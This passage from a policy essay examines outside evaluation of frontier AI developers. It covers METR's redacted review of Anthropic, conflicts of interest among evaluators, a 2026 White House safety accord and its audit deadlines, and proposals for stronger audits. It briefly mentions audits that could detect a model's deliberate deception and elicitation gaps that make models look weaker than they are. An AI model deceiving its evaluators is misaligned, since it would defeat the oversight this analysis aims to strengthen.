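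The public still sees much less. METR agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Outsiders know from these disclosures that most of the key evidence is missing.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing research secrets could speed up the progress that makes the threshold worrying. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can usually rely on an expert's summary of clear evidence, but a single reviewer's summary is a poor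 substitute for evidence that experts could reasonably disagree about.

A second reviewer with the same access would help more than a longer public summary. If both reviewers independently reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to trust it, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything more.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic chose METR but does not fund it. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. According to its fundraising page, METR cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. These rules avoid the dependence on customers that distorted credit ratings.

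Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot restrain Anthropic because it has too few staff, it is too close to the company, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to step aside if the rules for accountants applied to it.

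The criticism about authority is right, because bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive gave as a precedent, have legal powers that a guest in the office lacks. The criticism about personal ties is only partly right. For formal reviews of its Risk Reports, Anthropic bars reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in the company. It also bars anyone with a relative, partner or housemate there. These rules cover the most obvious conflicts, but not friendships, shared offices or the hope of a future job.

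Others think evaluators are biased in the opposite direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing AI risks. Someone from that movement might rate a model's risk too high because they already expect AI to be dangerous. If they are friends with Anthropic's staff, they might instead rate it too low. These biases can't be relied on to cancel out, so a developer would do better to use several evaluators with different backgrounds.

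Anthropic has started to use outside evaluators. It has brought in SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Accenture adds staff, but it has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic and would risk losing other business by publishing a damaging assessment. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

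### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

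The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan (2026) lists the dates they agreed on in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
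| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the companies must have the standards to be audited. This could be an advantage if the auditors help make vague standards measurable, but an auditor who helps write a standard may be reluctant to criticise it later. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

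It is unclear whether auditors under the voluntary safety pact will examine ratings at all. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could confirm that every safeguard for a High model was running properly without asking whether the model should have been rated Critical. But the pact also covers monitoring capabilities, so an ambitious auditor could reasonably ask to see the tests behind a rating.

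Under the accord, each company still hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but her question is fair because a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor who knows little about testing frontier models.

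On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Such a board might have the power to change a tier, but he gave no details of its members or authority.

### What a real audit would need

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published eleven days before the accord. They ask developers to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged staff and let them speak directly to the board. Under the letter's conditions, payment must not depend on the findings, and an evaluator must not have other significant business with the developer. The signatories also want evaluators protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unwelcome.

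Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets some of these conditions, particularly on access and pay. It falls short on redactions, which the letter would allow only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, and METR has no guaranteed funding if it falls out with Anthropic. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The signatories regard embedded evaluators as a supplement to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a replacement for them.

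*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to describe how much an audit can prove. The lowest is a short audit with limited inside information, and the highest is continuous verification that could detect deliberate deception. A reader would then know whether "audited" meant that someone had read a report for three weeks or had checked the company's records for a year. By this standard, a review that assumes the company's good faith cannot give high assurance, however well the reviewers do it.

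A narrower proposal is a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer followed its own framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues expected these reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders more confidence, but warned that they could leak sensitive information, add costs and damage a company's reputation. Anthropic already promises such a review about once a year. Reviews could help most in cases like OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where a reviewer could have ruled on the unclear clause before the model's release.

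A developer can follow its procedure and still assign the wrong tier. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. A compliance reviewer could catch the delay by checking dates, but would need technical skill to notice the omissions, which could have made a model look weaker than it was. Anthropic judged that neither problem had made its models meaningfully less safe. Its annual review still covers only procedure.

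Time is another constraint. Krywko (2026) warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even with good methods, the most worrying abilities now take a long time to test. Astra needed 29 hours for its first working attack on a browser. Ruling out a success rate above 1% would take 299 failed attempts. At 29 hours each, these would take almost a year if run one after another, but 13 copies of the model working around the clock could finish them in 30 days.

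An evaluator can make up for a short testing period by running more copies of the model at once, if the developer provides the computing power. Extra copies help less with the human work of designing tests, improving the model's tools and understanding why it failed. A developer that gives evaluators a nearly finished model two weeks before its release leaves little time for this work, or for changing the tier without delaying the launch.

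An industry body could run tests on a fixed schedule that no single developer controls. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that it be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is funded by US brokerage firms and can fine or expel them.

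Brokerage firms pay their regulator, but most can't switch to a more lenient one because the law requires them to join. If the law also required AI developers to join a body that checks their ratings, they could fund it without it having to compete for their business, and it could be given the power to raise a tier. Without that requirement, a developer that disliked its rating could leave.
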